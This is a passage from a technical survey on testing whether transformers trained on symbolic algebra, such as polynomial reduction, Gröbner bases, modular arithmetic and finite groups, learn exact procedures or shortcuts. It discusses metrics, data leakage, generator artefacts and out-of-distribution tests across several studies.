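del Río and England (2023), in *Data Augmentation for Mathematical Objects*, found the same bias independently and separated two possible reasons for the repair. Renaming each system once at random balances the answers without adding data, whereas including all six versions also makes the training set six times larger. On a balanced test set, their random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, went from 35% to 52% with balancing and to 63% with all six versions. Both effects look real, although the test set had only 204 items, which makes each figure uncertain by about seven points.

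If a researcher applies renaming before splitting the data, renamed copies of the same system can end up in both the training and test sets. Del Río and England avoid this by splitting the data first.

Near-copies also occur without renaming. Piotrowski, Urban and colleagues (2019), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Symbolic Rewriting?*, replaced every constant in the integration data with the same token and ignored signs. After this, only 75% of the backward test problems, 35% of the forward ones and 24% of the integration-by-parts ones differed from everything in the training set. Dersy, Schwartz and Zhang (2022), in *Simplifying Polylogarithms with Machine Learning*, ran a similar check on their own data and found that 56 to 84% of test items were unique. They warned that the check could miss copies in which the terms of a sum were reordered.

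It isn't clear how much near-copies of training items inflate a test score. In experiments on simplifying polynomials, Piotrowski and colleagues removed test items that differed from training items only in variable names. These made up 5 to 15% of the total, and removing them lowered accuracy by one or two points. A network that can integrate 26x⁴² but not 88x⁴² also gets little help from a near-copy with a different constant. It is safest to report accuracy both with and without the copies.

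### What counts as a correct answer

Suppose the right answer is 3x + 4y + 1. *Learning to Compute Products of Polynomials with Transformers* (Song, Wang and Chen, 2026) uses a graded series of metrics that includes these four.

| Metric, from strict to lenient | An output that passes here but not one row up |
|---|---|
| Exact sequence | 3x + 4y + 1 |
| Correct up to order | 4y + 3x + 1 |
| Mathematically equal | 2x + 4y + x + 1 |
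| Right support | 3x + 5y + 1 |

Scoring answers by exact sequence rather than by mathematical equality can reverse the conclusion drawn from a test. In one study, transformers tested on products of sparse polynomials in three variables scored 66 to 77% by exact sequence, depending on how the tokens represented numbers, and 94 to 99% by mathematical equality. Nearly all the difference came from the order of the terms. That order is only a convention in a product, but it deserves a closer look in a test of reduction, because finding a leading term also requires comparing terms.

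Support accuracy can mislead in the other direction, by suggesting that a network knows the structure of the answer and only gets the arithmetic wrong. On products of two dense polynomials of degree 7 in one variable, the same kind of network got no answer right but scored 89 to 94% on support. Such a product nearly always contains all fifteen powers from x¹⁴ down to the constant. If the factors have no zero coefficients, a rule that always writes all fifteen would have the right support about 90% of the time, by a rough calculation, so a network could get most of that score without doing any multiplication.

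Two reasonable metrics can give different accuracies for the same approximate answers. Charton checked a network's predicted inverse P of a matrix M by testing whether PM was close to the identity matrix, and accuracy was 89.0%. When he instead measured how close P was to the true inverse, the same predictions scored 98.2%.

The number of attempts allowed also affects measured accuracy. Lample and Charton count a problem as solved if any candidate from the beam search passes a symbolic check. On second-order differential equations, accuracy was 43% with one candidate and 81% with fifty. This is a fair measure of how useful the system is as a tool, but with fifty candidates the checker helps find the correct answer, so evidence about the network's own procedure should come from its first answer.

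### Failures of format, and of luck

A network can fail on a longer input because it cannot locate the right symbols, even if it could do the algebra. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, studied this using the addition of two whole numbers. Networks trained on up to 10 digits often went wrong at 11 digits by adding a digit next to the correct one. To remedy this, they labelled matching digits with the same letter, so that 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. With these labels, digits in reverse order and a suitable way of encoding positions, the best network trained on up to 40 digits added 100-digit numbers with over 98% accuracy. Its errors were about as common without a carry as with one. The labels make the task easier, so this success is evidence about adding and carrying, not about locating digits.

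Position encodings, the signals that tell a transformer where each token stands, can be out of distribution. If training stops at position 40, the network has not learned to use the signal for position 41. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, gave each training sequence an increasing series of positions drawn at random from a much wider range. Longer test sequences then used positions the network had already seen, and length generalisation improved substantially. The same problem arises with tokens. If no training polynomial contains x⁴, the embedding of the exponent token E4 has never received useful training. A simple control is to train the network to copy polynomials in the same format and test whether it can still copy them at the new size. If it can't, its failure to reduce polynomials of that size doesn't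 show whether it learned the steps of reduction.

Even after the format was repaired, accuracy on longer numbers still depended on chance. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten networks on the same data in the same order, with different random starting weights. All ten were perfect on the training lengths, with losses near zero, but their accuracy on longer numbers varied widely. A further experiment used three sets of starting weights and five data orders, and the order affected accuracy even when the starting weights were the same. Using a network with ten times as many parameters did not noticeably reduce the variation.

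The 98% figure comes from the best of ten runs. It shows that this architecture can hold a solution that works at 100 digits, and that training sometimes finds it. A single run, whether it succeeds or fails, doesn't show how often training finds that solution. Nobody can tell from the training loss which run found it.

### A test plan for one reduction

The following plan applies these lessons to a small case. A transformer receives two polynomials, g and f, and must output the remainder of g after reduction by f. The coefficients are in F₇, and the monomial order is lexicographic with x before y. The remainder is unique because a single polynomial is always a Gröbner basis.

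Exponents run from 0 to 3, g has up to three terms, and f has two or three. The training data obeys three restrictions:

- The leading term of f also has the highest total degree in f.
- No problem needs more than two reduction steps, always cancelling the largest possible term.
- Problems with a three-term f need at most one step.

Each restriction on the training data could lead the model to learn a different incomplete solution. Three special test sets each remove one restriction, and a fourth, ordinary test set keeps them all.

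| Test set | f | g | Correct remainder | Answer from an incomplete solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New leading terms | x + 2y² | xy + y³ | 6y³ | 4xy, if the network picks the term of highest total degree |
| More steps | xy + 4 | x³y³ | 6 | 2xy, if it stops after two steps |
| New combination | xy + 2y + 4 | x²y | 3x + 4y + 1 | 5xy + 3x, if it does only one step with a three-term f |

In the top row, f has leading term x, so reduction replaces x with −2y², which is 5y² modulo 7. Then xy becomes 5y³, and adding y³ gives 6y³. Picking leading terms by total degree is a shortcut, like the c = 1 rule, and a network that does this would replace y² with 3x instead and end with 4xy.

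In the middle row, each step replaces xy with 3, so x³y³ becomes 3x²y², then 2xy, then 6. An answer of 2xy would be equally consistent with a shallow exact solution limited to two steps and with faithful execution with too few layers. The input is short and contains only familiar tokens, which removes the most likely format problems. For the same reason, the researcher should discard any problem whose answer contains an exponent above 3.

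As with the c = 1 rule, the researcher should count how many wrong answers match the prediction exactly, as well as how many answers are right. The researcher has to write down the predictions before the test, because it is easy to find some rule that fits the errors afterwards.

Passing all three special sets would still not show whether the network reduces step by step or substitutes 3 for every xy at once.

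The next step is to remove disguised copies from the ordinary test set. Multiplying f by a constant leaves the remainder unchanged, so xy + 4 and 2xy + 1 give the same remainder modulo 7. Multiplying g by a constant multiplies the remainder by the same constant. Replacing x with 2x throughout f, g and the remainder also gives a valid problem. Swapping x and y gives a valid problem only if the leading term of f still leads after the swap. This holds for xy + 4 but not for x + 2y², which becomes y + 2x². The leading term was x before the swap, but 2x² leads after it.

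A program can generate all the equivalent versions of a problem, at most 2 × 6⁴ = 2,592, and keep the alphabetically first as its fingerprint. No test item should share a fingerprint with a training item. This matters because the roughly 540 million possible pairs with a two-term f have, by a rough count, fewer than a million distinct fingerprints, so a million random training pairs would contain equivalents of a large share of any ordinary test set.

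The network's score should be compared with two baselines. The first, a nearest-neighbour baseline, finds the training problem that takes the fewest token changes to turn into the test problem, and returns that training problem's stored answer. A stronger version also searches the equivalent forms and rescales the answer. If the network does no better than this, its accuracy is not evidence that it does more than retrieve answers. The second baseline copies g, which is correct whenever no reduction is possible, so problems with zero steps should be scored separately.

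Each test set should have at least 1,000 problems. The 95% margin of error for an accuracy p on n problems is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or ±1.9 percentage points for 90% accuracy on 1,000 problems. Even if a network answers all 1,000 correctly, its true error rate could still be about 0.3%. These figures cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test problems. Results also vary with the starting weights and the order of the training data, so the researcher needs to train at least five networks that differ in both and report the results for all of them. Any later analysis of a network's internals must use a network whose own test results are known, since one trained from another seed may have learned something different.

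### Measuring the distance from the training data

These test sets classify each input as either inside or outside the training distribution. Voigt and colleagues instead measured how far each test item lies from the training data. Their setting was small enough to list every program, about seven million in all. Each was an arithmetic program in one variable, x, with at most six operations, such as addition, sine or square root. A transformer was given 1,000 input-output pairs and had to write a program that produced them. The researchers assigned each program two positions, one based on the structure of its formula and the other on the shape of its graph.

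The researchers trained on programs from the central region of each space, which held 80% of the total, and tested on programs further out. Unfamiliar graph shapes made no difference: the network solved 13.1% on the first try both inside and outside the central region. Unfamiliar structures reduced the success rate from 18.8% to 13.0%, averaged over five runs. Larger networks did better overall, but the gap remained at every size tested, up to eight layers. Since any program with the right outputs counts as correct, some of that 13.0% may be familiar formulas that compute the same function. The figure may therefore overstate the network's ability to write new structures.

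The choice of training data also affected accuracy under density shifts. Networks trained on data sampled to cover many graph shapes solved 30.5% of test items sampled the same way, but only about 10% of items sampled in the other ways. Networks trained on data sampled for variety in both structure and behaviour solved about 19% of the items in every test set.

Under these density shifts, the problems that a network solved were closer on average to a training example than those it failed. Voigt and colleagues read this as a sign that the networks interpolate between known programs instead of composing new ones. That is plausible, but programs close to the training data may also be simpler. For the reduction task, a researcher could separate these two explanations by comparing problems that need the same number of steps and have equally long answers, but differ in their distance from the training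 set. An exact procedure should be equally accurate on all of them, while retrieval should become less accurate with distance.

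## Experiments on polynomial systems trained from problem and answer alone

Transformers that compute Gröbner bases have mostly been tested on problems drawn in the same way as their training problems. Kera and colleagues chose this deliberately, arguing that no transformer can be an efficient tool for Gröbner bases in general, because the task is NP-hard and networks do best on familiar data. Users usually know what kind of system they want to solve, so they can train a transformer for accuracy on that kind. This is reasonable for a tool, but accuracy on familiar problems doesn't show what the network learned, which depends heavily on how the training problems were made.

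### Building the problem from its answer

Kera and colleagues needed a million solved systems for each network. They used backward generation because solving that many systems would take too long and random systems are often useless. Three random equations in two unknowns, for example, usually have no common solution, so their basis is {1}.

The first step is to draw a basis in "shape position". Such a basis has one polynomial h in the last variable alone. For every other variable xᵢ, it has a polynomial xᵢ − gᵢ, where gᵢ also contains only the last variable and has a lower degree than h. The basis {x − 6y², y³ + 1/12} from the worked example has this form. A system with finitely many solutions, none repeated, nearly always has a basis of this form after a random linear change of coordinates, if the field is large enough. Any h and any gᵢ of lower degree give a valid reduced basis, so drawing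 an answer only requires drawing coefficients. In the experiments, h has degree at most 5.

The second step disguises the basis. The generator writes the basis elements as a column G and computes

F = U₁ · P · U₂ · G.

U₂ is a matrix of polynomials with ones on the diagonal and zeros below it, so it adds multiples of later basis elements to earlier ones. It can also append up to two zero rows. P shuffles the rows, and U₁ adds multiples of lower rows to higher ones. These steps are reversible, so F has the same reduced basis as G. The polynomials in U₁ and U₂ have at most two terms and degree at most 3. For five variables over the rationals, the generator made 1,000 pairs in 8 seconds. Buchberger's algorithm took 1,411 seconds on the same systems, even with a five-second limit per system.

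With more variables, the problems became too long for a standard transformer. Kera and colleagues kept them under 5,000 tokens by lowering the "density" of U₁ and U₂ from 1.0 for two variables to 0.6 for three, 0.3 for four and 0.2 for five. They trained a separate transformer for each setting, with six encoder and six decoder layers, and tested it on 1,000 systems. The table gives exact accuracy and then support accuracy, both in percent.

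| Variables | Rationals | F₇ | F₃₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.7 / 95.4 | 72.3 / 79.1 | 46.8 / 77.3 |
| 3 | 88.7 / 92.0 | 78.1 / 83.2 | 50.2 / 80.9 |
| 4 | 90.8 / 94.0 | 71.3 / 84.6 | 51.1 / 83.7 |
| 5 | 86.5 / 90.6 | 84.3 / 88.5 | 28.6 / 77.9 |

Over F₃₁, the networks found the right terms in about 80% of cases but often gave them wrong coefficients. Kera and colleagues conclude that the networks struggle with modular arithmetic. The gap is even clearer in a variant that predicted each coefficient as a real number, which the researchers then rounded to an element of the field. Over F₃₁, this variant got the whole answer right in at most 6% of cases but found the right terms in 73 to 80%. An exact method needs the coefficients to know which terms cancel, so this network probably found many of the terms in some other way. It may also have computed the coefficients internally and lost them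 in the rounding.

The rational problems were also shorter, because the generator limited the size of their coefficients. With two variables they averaged 15 terms, compared with 20 over F₇. The difference in length may account for part of the gap between the fields, but not all of it, because with four variables the problems were almost equally long and the gap was still 19 points.

Kera and colleagues also trained on "Cauchy modules", bases built from a list of n roots and all its reorderings. Accuracy was 98.7% over F₇ with two variables and 93.8% over F₃₁, but these results look much better than they are because there are few possible answers. For two roots r and s, the basis is {x + y − (r + s), y² − (r + s)y + rs}, up to the naming of the variables, so it depends only on which two roots the generator drew. If the roots are distinct, there are just 21 different answers over F₇ and 465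 over F₃₁. With a million training pairs, each F₇ answer appeared tens of thousands of times, and the network's task amounted to sorting problems into 21 classes. Shape-position bases are far more varied, with more than a hundred million over F₇ with two variables when h has degree 5.

### What the generator gives away

A small case shows how much easier these problems can be than they look. Over F₇ the worked example has the basis g = x + y² and h = y³ + 3. Suppose that U₂ adds y·h to g, P swaps the rows, and U₁ adds x times the new second row to the first. The resulting problem is

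x² + xy⁴ + xy² + 3xy + y³ + 3 and x + y⁴ + y² + 3y.

Subtracting x times the second polynomial from the first leaves y³ + 3. Subtracting y times that result from the second leaves x + y². These two reduction steps recover the whole basis, so no S-polynomial is needed.

The same is true of every two-variable system that this generator can produce, at any density. U₁ never changes the last row, which is either h or g + u·h for some polynomial u. Reducing the other rows by the last one gives the missing partner, and one more reduction separates g from h. (If the generator lists h before g, a similar argument works.)

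The original problem, x² + 3y and 2xy + 1, has the same basis over F₇, but neither leading term divides any term of the other polynomial, so Buchberger's algorithm can't reduce anything until it has formed an S-polynomial. The generator can therefore never produce this system, and the two-variable accuracies, however high, are no evidence that a network has learned to form S-polynomials. This argument concerns only the data and doesn't show that the networks use the easier route. A score of 72% over F₇ suggests that they had not fully mastered that route either.

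The proof does not extend to three or more variables, because reducing by one row can change terms that belong to another. In those cases, though, the low density creates a different regularity. If most entries above the diagonals of U₁ and U₂ are zero, multiplying by the two matrices leaves some basis elements unchanged, so part of the answer appears in the problem.

How often this happens depends on the definition of density, which Kera and colleagues do not give. Malhou and colleagues, who used the same generator for their HATSolver networks, describe density in one place as the proportion of nonzero terms in U₂ and in another as the proportion in the "generated polynomials". The following figures are for five variables and a density of 0.2, assuming that P is a uniformly random shuffle and that each entry is independently zero or nonzero.

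| Meaning of density 0.2 | Average number of the 5 answer elements that stand in the problem | Systems with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the entries above the diagonal are nonzero in both matrices | 2.3 | 97% |
| The same, but only in U₂ | 0.7 | 67% |
| No entry is zero, only the polynomials are shorter | 0.2 | 20% |

The first reading best fits Kera and colleagues' description, since they say they lowered the density of both matrices. Some of the solved problems they print contain parts of their answers. One two-variable problem includes x + (2/5)y, and its answer is {x + (2/5)y, y² − 4}. A three-variable example and a four-variable example also each contain an element of their answers.

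Copying such a polynomial is not necessarily a shortcut in the sense used here, because an exact algorithm would keep it too. If a system in shape position contains a polynomial xᵢ − p, where p involves only the last variable and has a lower degree than h, then that polynomial must belong to the reduced basis. But a network can get much of the answer right by recognising the form of a polynomial, and exact accuracy does not separate problems that allow this from problems that don't. A simple remedy would be to report accuracy separately by the number of answer elements already present in the problem.

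### Smaller problems, lower scores

Kera and colleagues ran two out-of-distribution tests, although out-of-distribution accuracy was not their aim. In the first, they changed how the generator draws random polynomials. The original version picks terms uniformly from all those up to a maximum degree, and since most of those terms have a high degree, so do most of the polynomials. The new version first draws the maximum degree at random. Every system it produces could also have occurred in training, so this is a density shift. The new problems are smaller. Over F₇, the average problem shrank from 20 terms to 13, and the average answer from 6.3 terms to 3.7.

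| Field (2 variables) | Usual test: exact / support | Smaller problems: exact / support |
|---|---|---|
| Rationals | 93.7 / 95.4 | 83.8 / 86.7 |
| F₇ | 72.3 / 79.1 | 52.9 / 62.0 |
| F₃₁ | 46.8 / 77.3 | 36.1 / 54.4 |

An exact algorithm would usually have less to do on these problems, but the networks did worse. Over F₃₁, support accuracy fell by 23 points, so errors in the coefficients alone can't explain the drop. The networks had probably learned, in part, what answers usually look like, including their typical degree, much as the integration networks had learned that integrals tend to be short.

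The second test used Katsura systems, a standard benchmark for Gröbner basis programs. With two variables, the system is x + 2y − 1 and x² − x + 2y². One round of reduction solves it, because replacing x with 1 − 2y in the second polynomial gives 6y² − 2y, and the first polynomial is already part of the answer. The networks failed on the two-, three- and four-variable versions over all three fields, and their outputs were not well-formed polynomials.

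This result counts against the idea that the two-variable network had learned to reduce one polynomial by the other in general, since that would have been enough to solve the Katsura problem. But the output was malformed, so it is weak evidence about the network's algebra. The Katsura problem has six terms, far fewer than a typical training problem, and the network may have failed to produce the right format for such a short input. Kera and colleagues did not report whether it could copy a system of that size.

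Kera and colleagues looked for test systems on which general-purpose programs ran out of time. In several cases Buchberger's algorithm had not finished after 100 seconds, while the transformer wrote the correct basis in less than 0.4 seconds. A twelve-layer network is very unlikely to have carried out that run of the algorithm, but this doesn't show that it used a shortcut, because an exact method could also find the answer quickly. A program designed for systems with finitely many solutions finished within 0.2 seconds on every system in their list.

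### A proof that the data are general

Kambe, Maeda and Vaccon (2025), in *Geometric Generality of Transformer-Based Gröbner Basis Computation*, defend the generator with a theorem. For a fixed basis G, they consider the set of all systems of m polynomials that have the same solutions and algebraic consequences as G. They prove that, under certain conditions, the systems that a generalised version of the generator can produce are "Zariski dense" in this set. This means that any polynomial equation in the coefficients that holds for all the generated systems also holds for every system in the set.

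Density of this kind excludes some bad datasets. In the family x² + ay, bxy + c, the systems with c = 1 are not dense, because they all satisfy c − 1 = 0, so a generator with a dense set of outputs could not produce only those systems. But density does not determine how often each system appears. The systems in which c is a whole number above one million are dense in the family over the rationals, since no nonzero polynomial vanishes at infinitely many whole numbers. A network trained only on those systems would have no examples with a small value of c.

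The conditions also exclude most of the actual experiments:

- The field must have a property that the rationals have and finite fields lack. Over a finite field with a degree limit, there are only finitely many systems, and a finite set is dense only if nothing is missing from it.
- The system must have at least twice as many polynomials as variables. Kera and colleagues used at most two more polynomials than variables, so among their settings only two-variable systems with four polynomials qualify.
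- The theorem assumes that a certain set defined by polynomial equations does not split into smaller pieces. Kambe and colleagues call this a heuristic and have not proved it.
- The generalised generator multiplies any number of elementary matrices with entries of any degree. The one used for training multiplies two sparse matrices and a shuffle, with entries of degree at most 3.

The condition on the number of polynomials matters. With two polynomials in two variables, the matrix that turns the basis into the problem always has a constant determinant, because the generator uses only reversible steps. For the worked example over the rationals, the matrix has rows (x + 6y², 36y) and (2y, 12), and its determinant is 12x. Reducing that by the basis gives 72y², which isn't a constant. Having a constant determinant after this reduction is a polynomial condition on the coefficients. All the generated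 systems meet it and the worked example does not, so the generated systems are not dense in this case.

Kambe and colleagues suggest that density may explain why accuracy is higher over the rationals than over finite fields, but they also note that modular arithmetic is hard for transformers. The high support accuracy over F₃₁ suggests that arithmetic is the more likely explanation. The theorem describes the collection that the training problems come from, and a network trained on a perfectly general collection could still learn any of several procedures, or an approximation that works on the most common systems.

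### Thirteen variables and a shift in density

In a standard transformer, the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the input length, and polynomial systems get long quickly. A dense system of seven polynomials in five variables, with degree up to 10, could take 147,147 tokens. HATSolver, by Malhou and colleagues, uses the tree structure of such a system. Attention first combines the tokens within each term, then the terms within each polynomial, then the polynomials within the system. The results then pass back down to the individual tokens. The researchers also trained the model on a curriculum that moves gradually from easy systems to harder ones.

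These changes extended the method from five variables to 13, over F₇. Malhou and colleagues compared the network with STD-FGLM, the specialised program that had been very fast on the smaller systems. They also trained a second network without the curriculum, on a million systems, all with density 0.9. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Density of the test systems | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 100 |
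|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy, trained on many densities | 52.5 | 47.1 | 55.2 | 61.2 | 60.8 |
| Exact accuracy, trained only at 90 | 13.5 | 18.4 | 20.1 | 33.9 | 28.6 |
| STD-FGLM finishes within two hours | 33.5 | 10.7 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 6.5 |

The first network is an impressive tool. It gave the exact basis for more than half of the densest systems, in about five minutes each, while STD-FGLM rarely finished. Malhou and colleagues infer from the first row that density alone does not determine how hard a problem is. Their limit of 400 terms per polynomial complicates this inference, because at full density it removed more than 90% of the systems and left only the smallest.

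The middle row is more useful for finding out what the network learned. Sparser systems are shorter, and the last row confirms that they are easier for an exact program. Yet the network trained at density 90 did worst on them, scoring about 14% at densities of 40 and below. Kera and colleagues found the same pattern in their test on smaller problems, which used a different architecture and far fewer variables. If the network's errors came mainly from slips in a long exact computation, shorter computations should have reduced them.

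Training on a range of densities largely removes the problem. Malhou and colleagues used the curriculum to train a standard transformer on systems with two to seven variables. For six variables, the training densities were 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Accuracy at the untrained density of 0.5 was 58%, compared with 63% at 0.33 and 59% at 0.67. The model interpolates well, which is consistent with either an exact procedure with occasional errors or a smooth collection of learned patterns. Testing on an unseen number of variables would be stricter, but they tested only numbers that occurred in training.

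HATSolver's accuracy per token was between 99.7% and 99.9%, but a rule based only on the form of the answer would get about 80% of the tokens right. With 13 variables, each term takes 15 tokens: one for the coefficient, 13 for the exponents and one for the sign or separator that follows. In a shape-position basis, every term except the leading ones contains only the last variable, so 12 of its 15 tokens are always zero exponents.

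### Changing the generator

Malhou and colleagues also compared backward problems with forward ones, which start from a random system and compute its basis. For three variables over F₇, they described each polynomial by its coefficients on the 364 terms of degree 11 or less. The forward polynomials spanned all 364 dimensions and the backward polynomials only 216. One reason is that powers of x in a backward problem can come only from the two matrices, whose entries have degree at most 3, and a single factor of x from the basis. The term x⁸ can therefore never appear, although x⁷ and z¹¹ might.

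A transformer scored 67% on the backward problems and 0.1% on the forward ones. Malhou and colleagues do not say which data they used to train the network for the forward test. If they used backward data, this would be the largest failure of transfer in any of these experiments. If they used forward data, the result would instead mean that the forward task is much harder to learn. In either case, the forward systems differ from the backward ones in their answers as well as their form.

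HATSolver was then tested on problems from a second backward generator, introduced in *Computational Algebra with Attention* (Kera, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2025). This generator multiplies the basis by a random matrix with more rows than there are variables. The resulting system almost always has the same basis if the field is large enough, and the matrix does not need the triangular structure that made the two-variable problems easy. On these problems, with five variables and full density, HATSolver scored 23% over F₁₇ and 24% over a field with 16 elements. A network of the same size, also trained for 24 hours on one processor, had scored 27% and 28% on seven-variable systems from the older generator. The five-variable systems should have been easier, so the slightly lower scores are some evidence that the older generator gives away part of the answer. The evidence is weak because the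 curriculum may also have differed.

Kera, Pelleriti and colleagues designed their generator for a different use of transformers, which is to help an exact algorithm compute border bases. These generalise Gröbner bases for systems with finitely many solutions. The algorithm multiplies each polynomial it has by each variable and reduces the products to see whether they add anything new, which most don't. For x − 1 and x² + y² − 1, it tries twelve products but needs only two. A transformer trained on records of past runs predicts which products are worth reducing.

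This made the computation up to 3.5 times faster. The algorithm can consult the transformer only a fixed number of times before it goes back to trying every product, so a wrong prediction can slow the computation but cannot change the result. We therefore cannot infer anything about the network from the correctness of the final basis. The network's task, predicting whether a reduction will end in zero, is closer to a single primitive than anything in the Gröbner experiments. It could do this by performing the reduction internally, or by recognising which leading terms tend to give useful products.

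### The missing direct test

None of these experiments tests the primitives directly. The Gröbner networks are scored on the final basis, and neither group looked inside them for an S-polynomial or a partly reduced remainder. Malhou and colleagues suggest that networks may need explicit training on such steps to generalise reliably beyond their training distribution.

A first test could use only the network's inputs and outputs. The 216 systems x² + ay, bxy + c over F₇ all have bases in shape position, with low exponents and familiar coefficients, but each requires an S-polynomial before any reduction can start. For each system, the original generator can produce problems with the same basis and about the same length that reductions alone can solve. The test would give both kinds of problem to a network trained on that generator's two-variable data. If the network solved the generated problems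 but failed on the 216 systems, it would have learned something narrower than Buchberger's algorithm. If it solved both, it would have some procedure, possibly Buchberger's algorithm or substitution, that works on problems its generator could never have produced.

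## Tests on fields, groups and rules absent from training

Kera and colleagues trained and tested a separate Gröbner network for each field, as is usual in this research. Good results over both F₇ and F₃₁ would show that the training method works in both fields, but not that any one network has learned steps that apply in both, because each network could have learned its own field's arithmetic as a fixed table. Testing whether a network has learned such steps requires running it on a field absent from its training data.

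### What a network needs for a new field

The polynomials in the worked example are written with the same tokens over F₇ and F₁₁, so the input must also contain the modulus, the addition and multiplication tables, or enough solved examples for the model to infer the field's arithmetic. A new token meaning "modulo 11" would not work, because its embedding would be untrained. Writing the modulus in digits avoids this problem.

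A second difficulty is that the same number token has different properties in different fields. In F₇, 5 is the inverse of 3 and equals −2, but in F₁₁ it is the inverse of 9 and equals −6. A network trained on one field can store such facts in the embedding of the token 5, and they will be wrong for the next field.

The terms of an answer should transfer more easily than its coefficients, because they are the same for all but finitely many primes. The coefficients depend on modular inverses, which change from field to field:

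| Number | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse in F₇ | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Inverse in F₁₁ | 6 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Inverse in F₁₃ | 7 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 11 |

The inverse of 2 is always (p + 1)/2, so a network could get the right answer for F₁₁ by interpolating between the answers for F₇ and F₁₃. For the inverse of 3, interpolation would give 7 or 8, but the right answer is 4. A network has to calculate such inverses, for instance with Euclid's algorithm, which takes several steps that each depend on the previous one. If the input includes the multiplication table, the network can instead find the entry where 3 times a number equals 1. The addition and multiplication tables together have 98 entries for F₇ and 1,922 for F₃₁.

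Some systems would reveal that a network ignores the modulus, even when it is scored by support accuracy. One example is the system x + 2y, 3x + y. Subtracting three times the first polynomial from the second leaves −5y, so the basis is {x, y} over F₇ and F₁₁. Over F₅ the difference is zero, so the basis is {x + 2y}, although the input looks the same.

The Gröbner experiments included no test of this kind. The closest evidence comes from simpler tasks, where researchers held out coefficients, moduli, groups, coordinate systems or combinations of operations.

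### New coefficients and new moduli

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, kept the modulus at 29 and varied the function. Each sequence contains up to 32 examples of z = ax + by modulo 29, and the network has to predict each z without being told a and b. The researchers trained the network on some of the 29² = 841 possible functions and tested it on the others. They also held out some pairs (x, y). This gives four test conditions, the hardest of which combines a new function with new inputs. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) uses the same four conditions.

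A six-layer network trained on few functions could only choose among those it had memorised. With about 256 or more training functions, it also solved new ones, but its accuracy on the training functions fell at the same time, which He and colleagues take as a sign that it had switched to working out a and b from the examples. At 256 functions, the ability to solve new ones faded later in training as memorisation took over again, so a test of the final network alone would have missed it.

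This is good evidence that a network can infer combinations of coefficients absent from training. But nearly every individual value of a and of b probably appeared in training, and the modulus was always 29. Finding a and b from two examples may require division modulo 29, and a network can memorise all 28 inverses.

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) tested transformers on new moduli in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* Their sequences come from linear congruential generators, which produce each number from the last by the rule xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + c modulo m. The network receives only the sequence and must predict the next number. When m was fixed at 2,048, a transformer with one layer and one attention head learned to do this for new values of a and c. New moduli required at least three layers, and networks succeeded on test moduli as large as 2¹⁶ = 65,536.

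The one-layer network does not appear to work by finding a and c and applying the rule. Take m = 8, a = 5 and c = 3, starting from 1:

1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, and then 1 again.

In binary, the last digit repeats every two steps and the last two digits repeat every four. A network can therefore copy the last two digits from four steps back and only has to predict the remaining one. Tao and colleagues found that accuracy rose in jumps at positions 2, 4, 8 and so on, as expected from this method, and that after each jump the network predicted more binary digits correctly. This procedure differs from the one that generated the data, though it works for any a and c. For new moduli, they report that the network first estimates m from the sequence and then uses its prime factors in a similar way.

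The test moduli were new but no larger than the largest ones in training. For a test modulus of 2,048, the training moduli ranged up to about 2,457, and good results required at least about 500 of them. All the number tokens had therefore occurred in training, and some training moduli were very close to the test modulus. Closeness alone may not help much, since nearby moduli can have different factors. 2,048 is a power of 2, while 2,047 is 23 × 89 and 2,049 is 3 × 683.

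The method also relies on m having small factors, which is a more serious limitation for algebra over F_p. Tao and colleagues tested only sequences that pass through all m numbers before repeating. If m is prime, this happens only when a = 1, so the generator just adds c each time. Their tests therefore include no division, and no multiplication in a prime field except by 1.

In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, a follow-up on harder generators, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) found that networks learned moduli of 2²⁰ and above only if the training data also included smaller moduli. The networks had trained on the large moduli too, so this result doesn't show whether they can handle moduli absent from training.

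### Symbols that change meaning in every sequence

In the experiments described so far, the token 5 always stands for the number 5. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) removed this fixed meaning in *In-Context Algebra*, which uses finite groups. A group is a set with one operation that is associative, has an identity element (which leaves every other element unchanged), and gives every element an inverse. The numbers 0 to n − 1 under addition modulo n form the cyclic group Cₙ. The rotations and reflections of a regular n-sided polygon form the dihedral group Dₙ, in which the order in which two elements are combined can matter.

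Each training sequence lists 200 facts of the form "kt = r", written with 16 letters. For every sequence, a program draws one or more groups and assigns letters to their elements at random, so a letter has no meaning outside its sequence. The four-layer transformer trained on the cyclic groups C₃ to C₁₀ and the dihedral groups D₃ to D₅.

With 200 facts, about 90% of questions repeat an earlier fact, so Todd and colleagues also tested on questions where neither xy nor yx had appeared. Accuracy was still above 99%. It was also nearly perfect on the three groups of order 8 that were missing from training. One of these, the quaternion group, is not cyclic, dihedral or a combination of smaller cyclic groups.

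A small case shows how a network can do this without knowing the group. Suppose a sequence contains

rk = k, kr = k, kk = t, rt = t, tt = k

and asks for kt. In a group, if y and z differ, then xy and xz also differ. The facts that start with k already have the answers k and t, so kt must be the remaining element, r. The letters could stand for addition modulo 3, with r as 0, but nothing in the argument uses numbers.

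Todd and colleagues call this closure-based cancellation and found evidence of it inside the network, along with copying and identity recognition. They tested each mechanism by intervening on the network's internal activity.

One attention head in the last layer does most of the copying from earlier facts in the sequence. Moving its output from a sequence that contains a repeated fact to one that doesn't raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head had an effect above 0.08. When the sequence gives yx but not xy, the same head copies the answer to yx, even in dihedral groups, where that answer is often wrong. On such problems, the head's top-ranked answer matched the symbol it attended to 97% of the time but was correct only 32.5% of the time. Copying yx is a shortcut in the strict sense because it is valid for cyclic groups but fails for others.

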